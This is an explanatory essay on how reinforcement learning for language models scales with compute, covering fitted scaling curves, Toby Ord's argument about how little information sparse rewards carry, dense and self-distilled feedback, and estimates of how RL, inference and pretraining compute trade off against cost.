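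Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token, and reports log-linear gains over thousands of RL steps. Its charts cover competition maths, competitive programming and SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software.

However, the long curve for maths and programming joins several runs. Along the way, the engineers raised the maximum answer length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and moved to newer base models. They carried progress over by training each new starting model on about a million rollouts from earlier RL, and did the same to recover when a run collapsed.

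In the ScaleRL experiments, longer answers and a different, larger model both raised the ceiling. The straight line may therefore be a series of S-curves, with each change to the set-up lifting performance as the previous curve began to flatten. If so, the chart is good evidence that a developer can keep improving a model through RL while also improving the rest of the set-up, but weaker evidence about how much more compute would help under a fixed recipe. The axis also leaves out the compute used to pretrain the newer base models.

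### A power law across model sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a third kind of curve. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems. Their measure of performance is the test loss L, the share of 500 held-out problems that the model fails. For a model with N parameters and RL compute C,

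log L(N, C) = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N0 / N)

E(N) sets the height of the curve, and k(N), the learning efficiency, determines how fast failures fall. Without logarithms, the failure rate L is proportional to C^(−k), where C is compute. Suppose k is 0.1 and the model initially fails 60% of the problems. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the failure rate by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. Three such increases raise the pass rate from 40% to 52%, 62% and then 70%, so the gains shrink from 12 points to 10 and then 8. Halving the failure rate takes about 1,000 times the compute.

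In the formula for k(N), learning efficiency rises with model size but levels off towards a maximum, K_max. A model with N0 parameters has half the maximum efficiency, and one with three times as many has three quarters of it. In the experiments, larger models learned more efficiently, but the improvement became small beyond 32 billion parameters. For the same total compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion one, because each of its steps used less compute and it could take more of them.

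The team used the smaller models to predict the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model, and the early part of each run to predict the rest. Both predictions closely matched the measurements. The same formula also fitted Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, although the largest Llama model solved about 50% of the held-out problems, compared with 59% for the largest Qwen model.

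Fitting a power law to the failure rate assumes that the success rate has no ceiling below 100%. That assumption is hard to test on models that still fail at least 40% of the problems, and Tan and colleagues link the constant efficiency to the phase of rapid improvement. The power law that Khatri and colleagues tried on their longest run had the same weakness.

These experiments also used small compute budgets, from about 10^16 to somewhat over 10^20 FLOP. By the earlier estimate for MiniMax's M4, 10^20 FLOP would be enough to generate and train on only about 250 groups of 16 long rollouts.

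### Changing the recipe as the budget grows

All these curves describe one set-up at a time, but a developer can choose a different set-up for a larger budget. The *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments measured what this adds for language models of 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. The researchers counted compute in rollouts:

C = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × number of updates

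One study fitted a separate S-curve for each number of rollouts per problem, then took the highest curve at each level of compute. With more rollouts per problem, performance rises more slowly at first but keeps improving for longer. A developer who raises the number of rollouts as the compute budget grows can therefore keep improving performance after any single curve has flattened, much as Microsoft did by changing other parts of its training recipe.

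Adding more rollouts per problem eventually stops helping. On the easier of two problem sets, 512 rollouts per problem remained the best choice at high compute, though the team tried up to 2,048. On the harder set, the benefit ran out at a smaller number. The researchers expect such a limit whenever the base model and the problems stay the same, and compare it to pretraining, where a larger model needs more data to keep improving. Their method may slightly overstate the best achievable scores, because it keeps only measurements that set a new record, and some of those will be high by chance.

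### A hundredfold forecast in video games

The longest extrapolation comes from RL on video games rather than language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks, without pretraining, to play Starpilot and Craftax.

The researchers at Google DeepMind measured performance with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. They compared every pair of agents on the same set of game levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated ratings from the results. The best rating at each compute budget rose log-linearly, by 241 points per tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent with a lead of that size beats the weaker agent on roughly four levels out of five.

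The team fitted the line to budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP. At 10^18, the forecast was 41 points too high in Starpilot and 45 too low in Craftax. At 10^19, a hundred times the largest budget in the fit, it was about 80 points too high in both games. Part of that gap may be because they trained only one network size at 10^19, and a better size might have come closer to the forecast.

The same method extrapolated poorly for raw game scores in both games. Elo ratings have no upper limit, so they can keep rising in a straight line where a pass rate would have to flatten. They also measure only how an agent compares with other agents, while a developer usually wants to know how many tasks a model will complete.

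Even the ratings hid irregularities. In Craftax, a larger network was ahead at 10^14 FLOP, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think the agents were giving up a skill they had already learned, fighting enemies, as they learned to enter a dungeon with larger rewards. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law can hold for every RL environment.

### Frontier models, growing task sets and long tasks

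No published fit appears to cover RL at the scale of today's leading models. The largest language model in these fits is Llama-4 Scout, from the ScaleRL study, with about 109 billion total parameters. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, while the biggest budgets reach millions. Microsoft's trillion-parameter model is much larger, but its charts show past progress and do not test a forecast.

The fits also assume a fixed collection of tasks, usually in one subject, whereas a developer can keep adding tasks of many kinds during training. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in two separate runs with the same number of tokens and the same FLOP. The runs divided the training data differently between tasks, environments (the software in which the model acts, with its tools and rules) and repeated attempts.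 Their success rates differed by 14 percentage points, so a curve based only on compute cannot describe both runs.

The team then fitted a separate power law to each of the three quantities, using the negative logarithm of the success rate as the loss. For the 8-billion-parameter model on software engineering, the exponents were 0.39 for environments, 0.24 for tasks and 0.10 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes about 24% of the loss that adding environments could ever remove. The equivalent figures are about 15% for tasks and 7% for attempts. The exponents ranked in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and task type that the team tried. If this ranking also holds for larger models, a developer that spends more compute on repeated attempts at the same tasks will meet diminishing returns much sooner than one that also builds new environments.

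These experiments come closest to a fit for agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions and reads the results. They cover models of at most 14 billion parameters, and He and colleagues claim only that the order of the exponents is general, since the values varied between settings. For tasks that take many hours, *EdgeBench* (2026) reports S-curves that fit the average score of five models on 134 tasks and correctly predict performance after 12 hours from the first 6.5 hours. These curves plot performance against the time an agent spends working in the environment, so they do not show how performance would change with more RL training.

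## How much a reward tells the model per unit of compute

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives one explanation for why RL needs so much compute. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. In RL with a pass/fail reward, it writes a whole rollout, often more than 10,000 tokens long, and then learns only whether it succeeded. Ord concludes that an hour of RL offers the model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than an hour of pretraining.

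### Counting the bits

In information theory, an outcome that had probability p carries −log2 p bits of information, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit and a less likely outcome carries more.

A language model chooses among roughly 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so for an untrained model the next token carries about 16 bits of information. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure drops to about 11. For most of pretraining, the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord puts the remaining information at about 3 bits. As a check, he divides GPT-4's estimated storage capacity, about 3 × 10^13 bits, by its roughly 10^13 training tokens, which also gives 3. This shows that the model had room for 3 bits per token, but not that it learned that much. Training also can't make some tokens predictable, such as the next number in a phone directory.

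If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a pass/fail reward is the entropy:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

At a success rate of 50%, a success and a failure each carry 1 bit. At 10%, a success carries 3.32 bits and a failure 0.15, for an average of 0.47 bits per rollout. At 1%, a success carries 6.64 bits, but successes are so rare that the average is only 0.08. The table shows these averages divided by the length of the rollout and compares them with pretraining at 3 bits per token.

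| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per token, 10,000-token rollout | Pretraining gives more by a factor of | The same for a million-token rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.000047 | 64,000 | 6.4 million |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 370,000 | 37 million |

If the model succeeds half the time and a pretraining token carries about one bit, Ord's range of 1,000 to 1 million corresponds to rollouts of 1,000 to 1 million tokens. With 3 bits per pretraining token, the same rollout lengths give a range of 3,000 to 3 million.

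The result therefore depends mainly on the length of the task. Ord's figure of 10,000 tokens is based on DeepSeek's R1 models, which used about 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per AIME problem. His figure of a million is a guess. The evaluation group METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half.

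The comparison also assumes that a token takes the same amount of compute in pretraining and RL. This is nearly right in FLOP, since generating a token adds only a third to the FLOP needed to train on it. The difference is larger in GPU-hours. If generation takes 80% of the time in an RL run, each token takes about five times as much chip time as it would in pretraining.

### Longer tasks and falling returns

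When a rollout has a single reward at the end, doubling its length halves the information per token. Ord cites METR's finding that the length of tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time, was doubling every seven months. If the number of tokens grew in proportion, the information per token would fall tenfold in about two years.

Longer rollouts also make it harder to tell which steps led to success, because every token gets the same score. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) studies a simplified problem in which a model that starts by choosing at random must make n correct choices in a row. It proves that with a reward only at the end, the number of rollouts needed grows at least as fast as 2^n / n, so ten more steps multiply it by several hundred. With an extra reward for the correct steps before the first mistake, the number grows only slightly faster than n. Rewarding only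 the end is much less of a problem for a model that already has some skill. Random guessing between two options gets 20 steps right about once in a million attempts, but a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of its attempts.

Sparse information means RL needs more compute, but does not by itself make returns diminish. If every bit took 30,000 times as much compute as in pretraining, the performance curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic scale and keep the same slope. The curve becomes flatter only if the information per FLOP falls during training.

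When rollouts get longer during training, performance can rise more slowly with compute than with the number of rollouts. The average length of R1-Zero's rollouts rose roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute produces only ten times as many rollouts. Performance that rises linearly with the log of the number of rollouts then rises half as fast with the log of compute. This could explain part, but not all, of the shortfall that Ord estimates from benchmark curves in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025).

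### Why tasks near a 50% success rate teach most

Entropy and several other measures of what a model can learn from a group of rollouts peak at a success rate of 50%. One of these measures is the chance that a group contains both successes and failures. For eight rollouts, *ThinkPrior* (2026) puts this chance at 99.2% when the success rate is 50%, but only 33.7% when it is 5% or 95%.

Among groups with both correct and wrong rollouts, balanced ones are more useful. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) counts the pairs of one correct and one wrong rollout that training can contrast. A group of 16 has 64 such pairs if half the rollouts succeed, but only 15 if one does. *Prompt replay* (2026) derives that the expected improvement from a small update scales with p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate, if training subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation.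 This product is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%, so a task the model solves 1% of the time provides about 4% of the maximum expected improvement. *SPEED-RL* (2025) finds that noise dominates the updates at success rates near 0% and 100%.

The weak signal near 100% is a problem for reliability, because many practical uses require success rates above 99%.

Developers can adjust the difficulty of training problems. The method in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and varies how much it reveals, so that the success rate stays near a chosen target. The paper cautions that the arguments for a 50% success rate, based on reward spread and contrasting pairs, are not proofs. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to harder problems. With its method, the model produced at least one correct rollout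 on a larger share of the training problems than with GRPO, and it kept improving when older methods stalled. The problems the model learns most from in the next update may therefore not be the best ones to emphasise over a whole run.

### Whether fewer bits mean less ability

Ord calculates an upper limit on the information a model can receive, but he acknowledges that this limit may be a poor guide to how much the model improves. R1-Zero, for example, was trained on 5.3 million rollouts. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* points out that these carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. A trillion tokens of pretraining at 3 bits each would carry more than 500,000 times as much, yet training on the rollouts raised R1-Zero's AIME score about fivefold.

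One explanation is that a bit of information from a reward is more useful than a bit from pretraining text. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, argues in reply to Ord that all the information in a reward concerns success at the task, while most of the information in pretraining text is irrelevant to it. A model that learns from a worked solution also learns its phrasing, and nothing marks which parts matter. In RL, whatever leads to success correlates with reward over many rollouts, and the rest tends to average out.

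If this is right, RL should need to store very little in the model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a model with 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 new numbers, which take up 26 bytes and adjust the frozen model through fixed matrices. RL raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and fine-tuning reached 84%. Fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

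Part of the GSM8K gain may come from learning to present answers correctly, because the same untrained model scores 88.2% in another of the team's comparisons. The model may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. The results on six harder maths benchmarks are more convincing. The average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when RL trained only 13 numbers and to 55.2% when it could change the whole model, so training 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of the gain. The experiment supports the idea that reward bits are unusually valuable, but it doesn't show that they take little compute to obtain, because it measures only the size of the change to the model.

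RL also has the advantage that the model learns from its own mistakes. A model that imitates a stronger one practises mostly in situations the stronger model gets into. As Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains, after an early mistake it may face a situation it has never seen and drift further off course. Training on the model's own rollouts is not enough by itself, though. According to *How Can LLM RL Work*, fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well than RL in practice, even though it gives feedback on every token.

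The small amount of information in rewards still limits what RL can teach. According to the same essay, RL could not teach a model a language from scratch, but it works when pretraining has already brought the model close to the desired behaviour. Ord suspects that this limit makes the gains from RL narrower. Pretraining on all kinds of text gave earlier models abilities their developers had not expected, whereas he predicts that RL will mostly improve performance on the tasks developers choose to train.

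### Feedback on every token

If sparse feedback accounts for much of the compute RL needs, denser feedback should reduce it. Partial credit adds little information. Counting how many of ten tests a program passes yields at most log2 11, or about 3.5 bits. Scoring every token could in principle yield thousands of bits.

Thinking Machines measured the effect directly by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with RL on maths, then using it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy wrote its own rollouts, and the teacher scored each token by how likely the teacher itself was to produce it. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, while RL had taken 70. Shorter rollouts and smaller batches also worked, so total compute fell by a factor of 50 to 100.

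That saving is large but much smaller than the increase in feedback, from one score per rollout to one for each of thousands of tokens. *SRPO* (2026) argues that feedback on T tokens makes learning correspondingly more efficient, but it too cites only 10 to 100 times fewer updates. The comparison by Thinking Machines also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. RL had to search for a good strategy before the copy could learn it, and Thinking Machines suggests that most RL compute goes into this search.

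A developer with the best model has no stronger teacher to use. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, let the model teach itself instead. Suppose it writes a program that crashes because of a division by zero. The software shows the model the error message and has it reassess the program it has already written, without generating a new one. Each token's score is then

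A_t = ln(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

If the model gives a token a probability of 40% at first and 10% when given the error, the score is ln(0.25), or −1.39, and training makes that token less likely. A token whose probability barely changes gets a score near zero.

On programming problems, self-distillation reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the rollouts and finished at 48.8%, against GRPO's 41.2%. It also works without error messages, by showing the model one of its own successful attempts at the same problem. On chemistry questions, 50 minutes of self-distillation matched five hours of GRPO training for one model. But on biology questions, GRPO was ahead after five hours for both models tested, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with self-distillation because it was poor at recognising its mistakes.

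Denser scoring explains only part of the improvement. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token scores into a single score per rollout, the method still beat GRPO, so the content of the feedback also helped.

Self-distillation is also biased, because it trains the model towards what it would have written if given a hint, which is not always what earns the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) therefore calls for a training objective closer to the reward. In *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026), the reward determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the self-teacher affects only the size of the change. *SIPO* (2026) combines the reward with token scores from a self-teacher that compares a correct and an incorrect context. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues note that it is still unclear when token-level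 feedback helps and when it hurts.

Some of the savings come from shorter answers. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) compares two forms of self-distillation on a 4-billion-parameter model. The newer one also trains the model to attend to the relevant parts of the text. Over 200 steps, the newer method generated 15.6 million tokens, compared with 59.7 million for the older one, and scored higher on all four benchmarks. Both methods gave dense feedback, but the older one used much of its budget on rollouts where the model repeatedly reconsidered its answer without improving it.

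## The estimate that RL needs far more compute than other ways to improve

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord estimated how fast performance rises with RL compute, which the amount of information in a reward does not determine. He mostly read slopes off charts that OpenAI had published, and he compared RL with pretraining and with inference, the computation that a finished model spends on each answer. He estimated that 10,000 times more RL compute would give the same improvement as 100 times more inference compute, and that matching 100 times more pretraining compute would take a million times more RL compute. The comparison with inference has much better support than the comparison with pretraining.

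### The two panels of the o1 chart

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* plots o1's pass@1 on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale, with RL training compute in the left panel and inference compute in the right. In each panel, the points lie close to a straight line as compute increases by a factor of about 100.

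Ord reads a rise from about 20% to 80% when inference compute increases 100-fold, but only from about 33% to 66% when RL compute increases by the same factor. The RL line is therefore about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% takes four factors of ten instead of two, or 10,000 times as much RL compute. By the same logic, ten times more RL is worth about as much as three times more inference, since three is roughly the square root of ten.

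These figures are rounded, but if we take them literally, a rise from 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL compute is a gain of 16.5 percentage points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a gain of 60 points would take about 4,300 times as much RL compute.

Ord finds nearly the same inference slope for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another set of AIME problems, and for several OpenAI models on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. For some other combinations of model and test, scores climb more slowly or level off below 80%. He has much less data on the RL slope, because developers rarely publish their training curves.

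In its reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI objected that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, that the chart has few points, and that such slopes often depend on details outsiders cannot see. The missing numbers are the least serious problem. OpenAI later published the chart with relative compute marked on the axis, and this version, which Ord reproduces in his revised *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), confirms the factor of 100. The absolute amounts are still secret, but the slope does not depend on them.

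The RL panel on the left is harder to interpret because models often write longer answers as RL goes on, as R1-Zero did. If o1's answers also grew longer during training, the panel includes some of the benefit of extra inference, and RL at a fixed answer length is worth less than the slope suggests.

### Checks against o3 and GPT-5

When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it published a longer training curve, which covers a 1,000-fold increase in RL compute for o1 and a further tenfold increase for o3. Over the whole range, the pass rate on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the slope in the o1 chart. At that rate, a 60-point gain would take about 7,400 times more RL compute.

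This is the best evidence for Ord's first figure because the curve covers the full factor of 10,000, so he did not have to extrapolate. However, the last part of the curve does not isolate the effect of RL. According to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, the company increased inference-time reasoning by a factor of ten along with training compute, so some of the final rise may come from longer answers.

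Comparing models at equal numbers of tokens avoids that problem. Ord finds from OpenAI's charts that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. This is what he expected from ten times more RL, provided o3 had no other important advantage, such as a better base model or better training problems.

Ord finds the same factor of three between o3 and GPT-5 on the software test SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But OpenAI has not said how much RL it used for GPT-5. Ord writes that the result would fit another tenfold increase, but this assumes the exchange rate that the comparison is supposed to confirm. He also argues that other developers probably get no better returns, since their models are about as good as OpenAI's. This is also weak evidence, because they may have used quite different amounts of RL to reach the same level.

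### The step to a millionfold increase

Each of the jumps from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. To estimate how much RL compute would produce the same improvement, Ord first converted training compute into inference compute. He cites Andy Jones (2021), who studied board games, and Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI (2023). By his account, both estimated that 100 times more training compute improves performance as much as roughly 1,000 times more inference compute. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same improvement, so matching one GPT jump would take roughly 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

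Ord calls this an educated guess. Doubling the number of factors of ten squares the inference figure, so any error in that figure is squared too. The RL figure would be 90,000 times if matching the pretraining jump took 300 times more inference, and 9 million times if it took 3,000 times more. Both estimates of the exchange rate also predate o1, so neither could account for models that learn through RL to reason at length.

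In an online discussion of the essay, one reader guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many factors of ten of compute as pretraining, whereas Ord's figures imply three times as many. By the reader's guess, a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute. Part of the argument was that while RL budgets were tiny, adding compute was cheaper than building better training problems. The reader expected developers to spend more on the problems as compute becomes the larger expense, which should improve the returns to compute. He, Chen and colleagues' finding that new environments help more than repeated attempts is consistent with this argument, but the guess has no more direct evidence behind it than Ord's estimate.

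### Why the early increases were cheap

RL could be a bargain despite these exchange rates because developers started with so little of it. If RL uses a fraction r of the compute spent on pretraining, the total is 1 + r times the pretraining compute. After a tenfold increase in RL it is 1 + 10r, so the total training cost grows by a factor of

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL compute before, relative to pretraining | RL compute after | Total training cost multiplied by |
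|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.01 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 |

Ord uses the step from 1% to 10% to illustrate the move from o1 to o3. OpenAI would have spent about 9% more on training to get an improvement that otherwise requires three times as many tokens in every answer, which triples the cost of running the model.

Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, scaling it further greatly increases total training compute. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that its RL compute had caught up with pretraining. Ord estimated that RL compute had by then grown about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. If RL and pretraining start out equal, another millionfold increase in RL would multiply the total by about 500,000. Ord rounds this to a million and calculates that xAI would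 have to replace each of Grok 4's 200,000 GPUs with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs each, and then use five years of the world's electricity production.

In October 2025, Ord expected one more cheap tenfold increase at the leading companies, and the November version allowed for one or two. He explained the second increase in February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He argued that RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and then tenfold again, because OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4.5 that it could afford ten times more training compute. He predicted a noticeable slowdown from 2027, and thought that adding compute would become perhaps half as important to AI progress as it had been since 2020. If SemiAnalysis is right that post-training already takes more than half of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute, these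 companies have little room left for cheap increases.

More RL can still be worthwhile after that. At r = 1, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 4.5 times the current training cost, while tripling the tokens in every answer adds twice the current cost of running the model. If the two improve the model equally, as Ord's exchange rate implies, RL is cheaper for any developer that will spend more than 2.25 times as much on running the model as it spent on training it. Ord notes that leading developers spend more on running their models than on training them.

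RL compute can't keep growing at this pace, though. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* projects that once RL compute catches up with overall training compute, it will grow only as fast as the overall figure, or about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about 20 months.

### The steepness that the estimate implies

The S-shaped curve from the ScaleRL study offers another way to express Ord's estimate. If the model starts at zero (R0 = 0) and can eventually solve everything (A = 1), the formula simplifies to

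R / (1 − R) = (C / C_mid)^B

The left side is the odds of success. The odds are 1/4 at a pass rate of 20% and 4 at 80%, 16 times higher. Raising the pass rate from 20% to 80% therefore takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute. This factor is 4 if the steepness B is 2, 16 if B is 1, and about 10,000 if B is 0.3.

The o1 chart gives the same value of B, about 0.3, without assuming that the line stays straight. Using 100 times more RL compute raised o1's success rate from one third to two thirds, which quadrupled its odds of success. At that rate, a 16-fold increase in the odds takes 10,000 times more compute. Each tenfold increase in RL compute doubles the odds, so a model at 50% would go to 67%, 80% and then 89%. The o3 curve gives a slightly higher B of 0.33. A tenfold increase in inference compute quadruples the odds, which corresponds to a B of 0.6.

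In the ScaleRL study, B was about 2 for maths. The standard run went from 20% to 80% of its total gain with only 4.2 times as much compute. The two results seem incompatible at first sight.

Part of the gap comes from measuring progress against different ceilings. The ScaleRL run was approaching a ceiling of 61%, while the calculation for o1 assumes 100%, and a curve with less far to rise can approach its ceiling with less compute. If the ScaleRL model solved 30% of the problems before RL, its pass rate rose by about 35 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute at the midpoint, compared with about 17 for the o1 curve. On that assumption, ScaleRL was about twice as steep in percentage points, although its B is more than six times higher.

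The rest is hypothesis, because OpenAI has not published the data needed to test it. One possibility is that the o1 and o3 curves average over problems of very different difficulty. If each problem had its own steep curve, and the midpoints of these curves were spread evenly over almost seven factors of ten in compute, the average would take about four factors of ten to rise from 20% to 80%. It would look like a straight line for most of the way. For problems with a narrower range of difficulty, the average would be steep, and any problems far too hard for the model would make it appear to hit a ceiling. That could describe the ScaleRL runs.

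Another possibility is that the OpenAI curves combine results from several set-ups, as Microsoft's did. In the ScaleRL experiments, allowing longer answers raised the performance ceiling but made models approach it much more slowly. If a developer kept improving its models through changes of this kind, a curve through its combined results would be much flatter than the curve for any single run.

Epoch AI favours a third explanation, that OpenAI's early recipes were inefficient. When RL was a tiny part of the training cost, the company had little reason to make it efficient. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's performance curve rises more than twice as steeply as GRPO's, though at much lower compute than o1 and o3 used. It also expects that better and more varied training tasks have improved the returns since then.

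The estimate is very sensitive to the slope. If a better recipe doubled the slope of the o1 curve, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more RL compute, the same as for inference, instead of 10,000 times more. It is uncertain whether a better recipe can do this, because the flatter GRPO curve may partly reflect that run's instability, and changing only the loss function of the finished ScaleRL recipe had little effect on B.

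### Gains from RL and gains from longer answers

RL improves a model's answers at a given length and also teaches it to make good use of much longer answers. The developer pays for the RL run once but pays for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord used benchmark data collected by Epoch AI to estimate how much of the gain came from RL alone and how much from longer answers. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. For each test, he drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths, with length on a logarithmic scale. Sonnet 3.5 scored a little below this line. He counted the gap between its score and the line, at the same answer length, as the gain from RL alone, and the line's rise beyond that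 length as the gain from longer answers.

| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier tested Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode off and attributed about half of the improvement to RL itself. They noted that even in this mode, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the earlier model. Ord's method corrects for that difference.

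Ord's result covers one pair of models, and if Sonnet 3.7 started from a better base model, even less of the gain came from RL. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) provides some evidence from within a training run. It reports that when a 36-billion-parameter model was trained on about 10,000 programming problems, accuracy rose log-linearly with the number of reasoning tokens. This fits Ord's account, although accuracy and the number of tokens could both rise during training without one causing the other.

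The split also depends on which change is counted first. Ord counts the gain from RL at the old answer length, then the gain from letting the model write more. One could instead start by letting the earlier model write 30 times as much. If that model had not learned to use the extra length, it would gain little, and nearly all of the 34-point improvement on MATH level 5 would be credited to RL. Ord's percentages are a good guide to how much of the improvement a developer must keep paying for, but they don't measure how much would have happened without RL.

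### Whether inference can replace RL

The same issue affects the exchange rate of 10,000 to 100. Taken literally, it implies that a developer could take a model from before a 10,000-fold increase in RL, let it think 100 times longer, and get the performance of the later model. In the online discussion, one critic used Grok 4 as an example to argue to Ord that this would not work. An early model's performance levels off however long it thinks, and the purpose of RL is to raise that level.

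Results in OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) support the critic. OpenAI gave o1 some further RL on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics as o1-ioi. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, and a hand-designed procedure chose which 50 to submit. It scored 213 out of 600. o3 later wrote about 1,000 candidates per problem, used a much simpler selection rule, and scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. On the contest site CodeForces, o1 had a rating of 1,673. Extra RL and the full selection procedure raised it to 2,214. An early version of o3 reached 2,724 without that procedure.

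Sampling many programs differs from thinking longer about one, and o3 also had newer training data. The number of candidates doesn't measure total inference compute, because o3 may have spent more tokens on each. The older model could also produce gold-medal work, scoring 362 when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. Its samples therefore included good programs, but the selection procedure had not found enough of them.

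METR (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. It sees some evidence that new models help most at high levels of spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. If so, there is no exchange rate between RL and inference for the hardest tasks, because no amount of inference with the older model would match the new one.

Ord largely accepted this in his reply. He said that most of the benefit of RL comes from making longer reasoning useful, and that his point was about cost, since a developer has to pay for the RL and then for the longer answers, and the second cost grows with use. He noted that many consumers pay about a dollar a day for AI and few would pay a thousand. The critic expected people to pay far more for models that complete longer and more valuable tasks.

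Epoch AI takes a position between the two. It agrees that more inference is often cheaper for tasks that a model can already solve by thinking longer, and that RL lets models do new tasks largely by making longer outputs useful. But it expects the high cost to be temporary because the price of any given level of capability falls quickly.

Spending per task can also rise simply because the tasks are bigger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from a rise in compute spending relative to what a person would charge for the same task. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long, its cost advantage over the person has not changed. Only a rise relative to the person's price makes AI less competitive with human labour.

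Another objection to Ord is that the extra compute for long answers need not recur every time a model is used. A developer can have a model reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model on them. Microsoft did something similar when it trained new starting models on rollouts from earlier RL. The compute saved depends on whether the new model can do the same work with fewer tokens or only learns to write equally long answers.

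### Reasoning beyond the lengths seen in training

The o1 exchange rates may also be out of date for models that can think productively for longer than they did in training. Tillman (2026) calls this compute extrapolation in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. If RL trains a model on answers of up to 100,000 tokens, compute extrapolation lets its performance keep rising when it uses a million, whereas a model without this ability gains nothing from the extra tokens.

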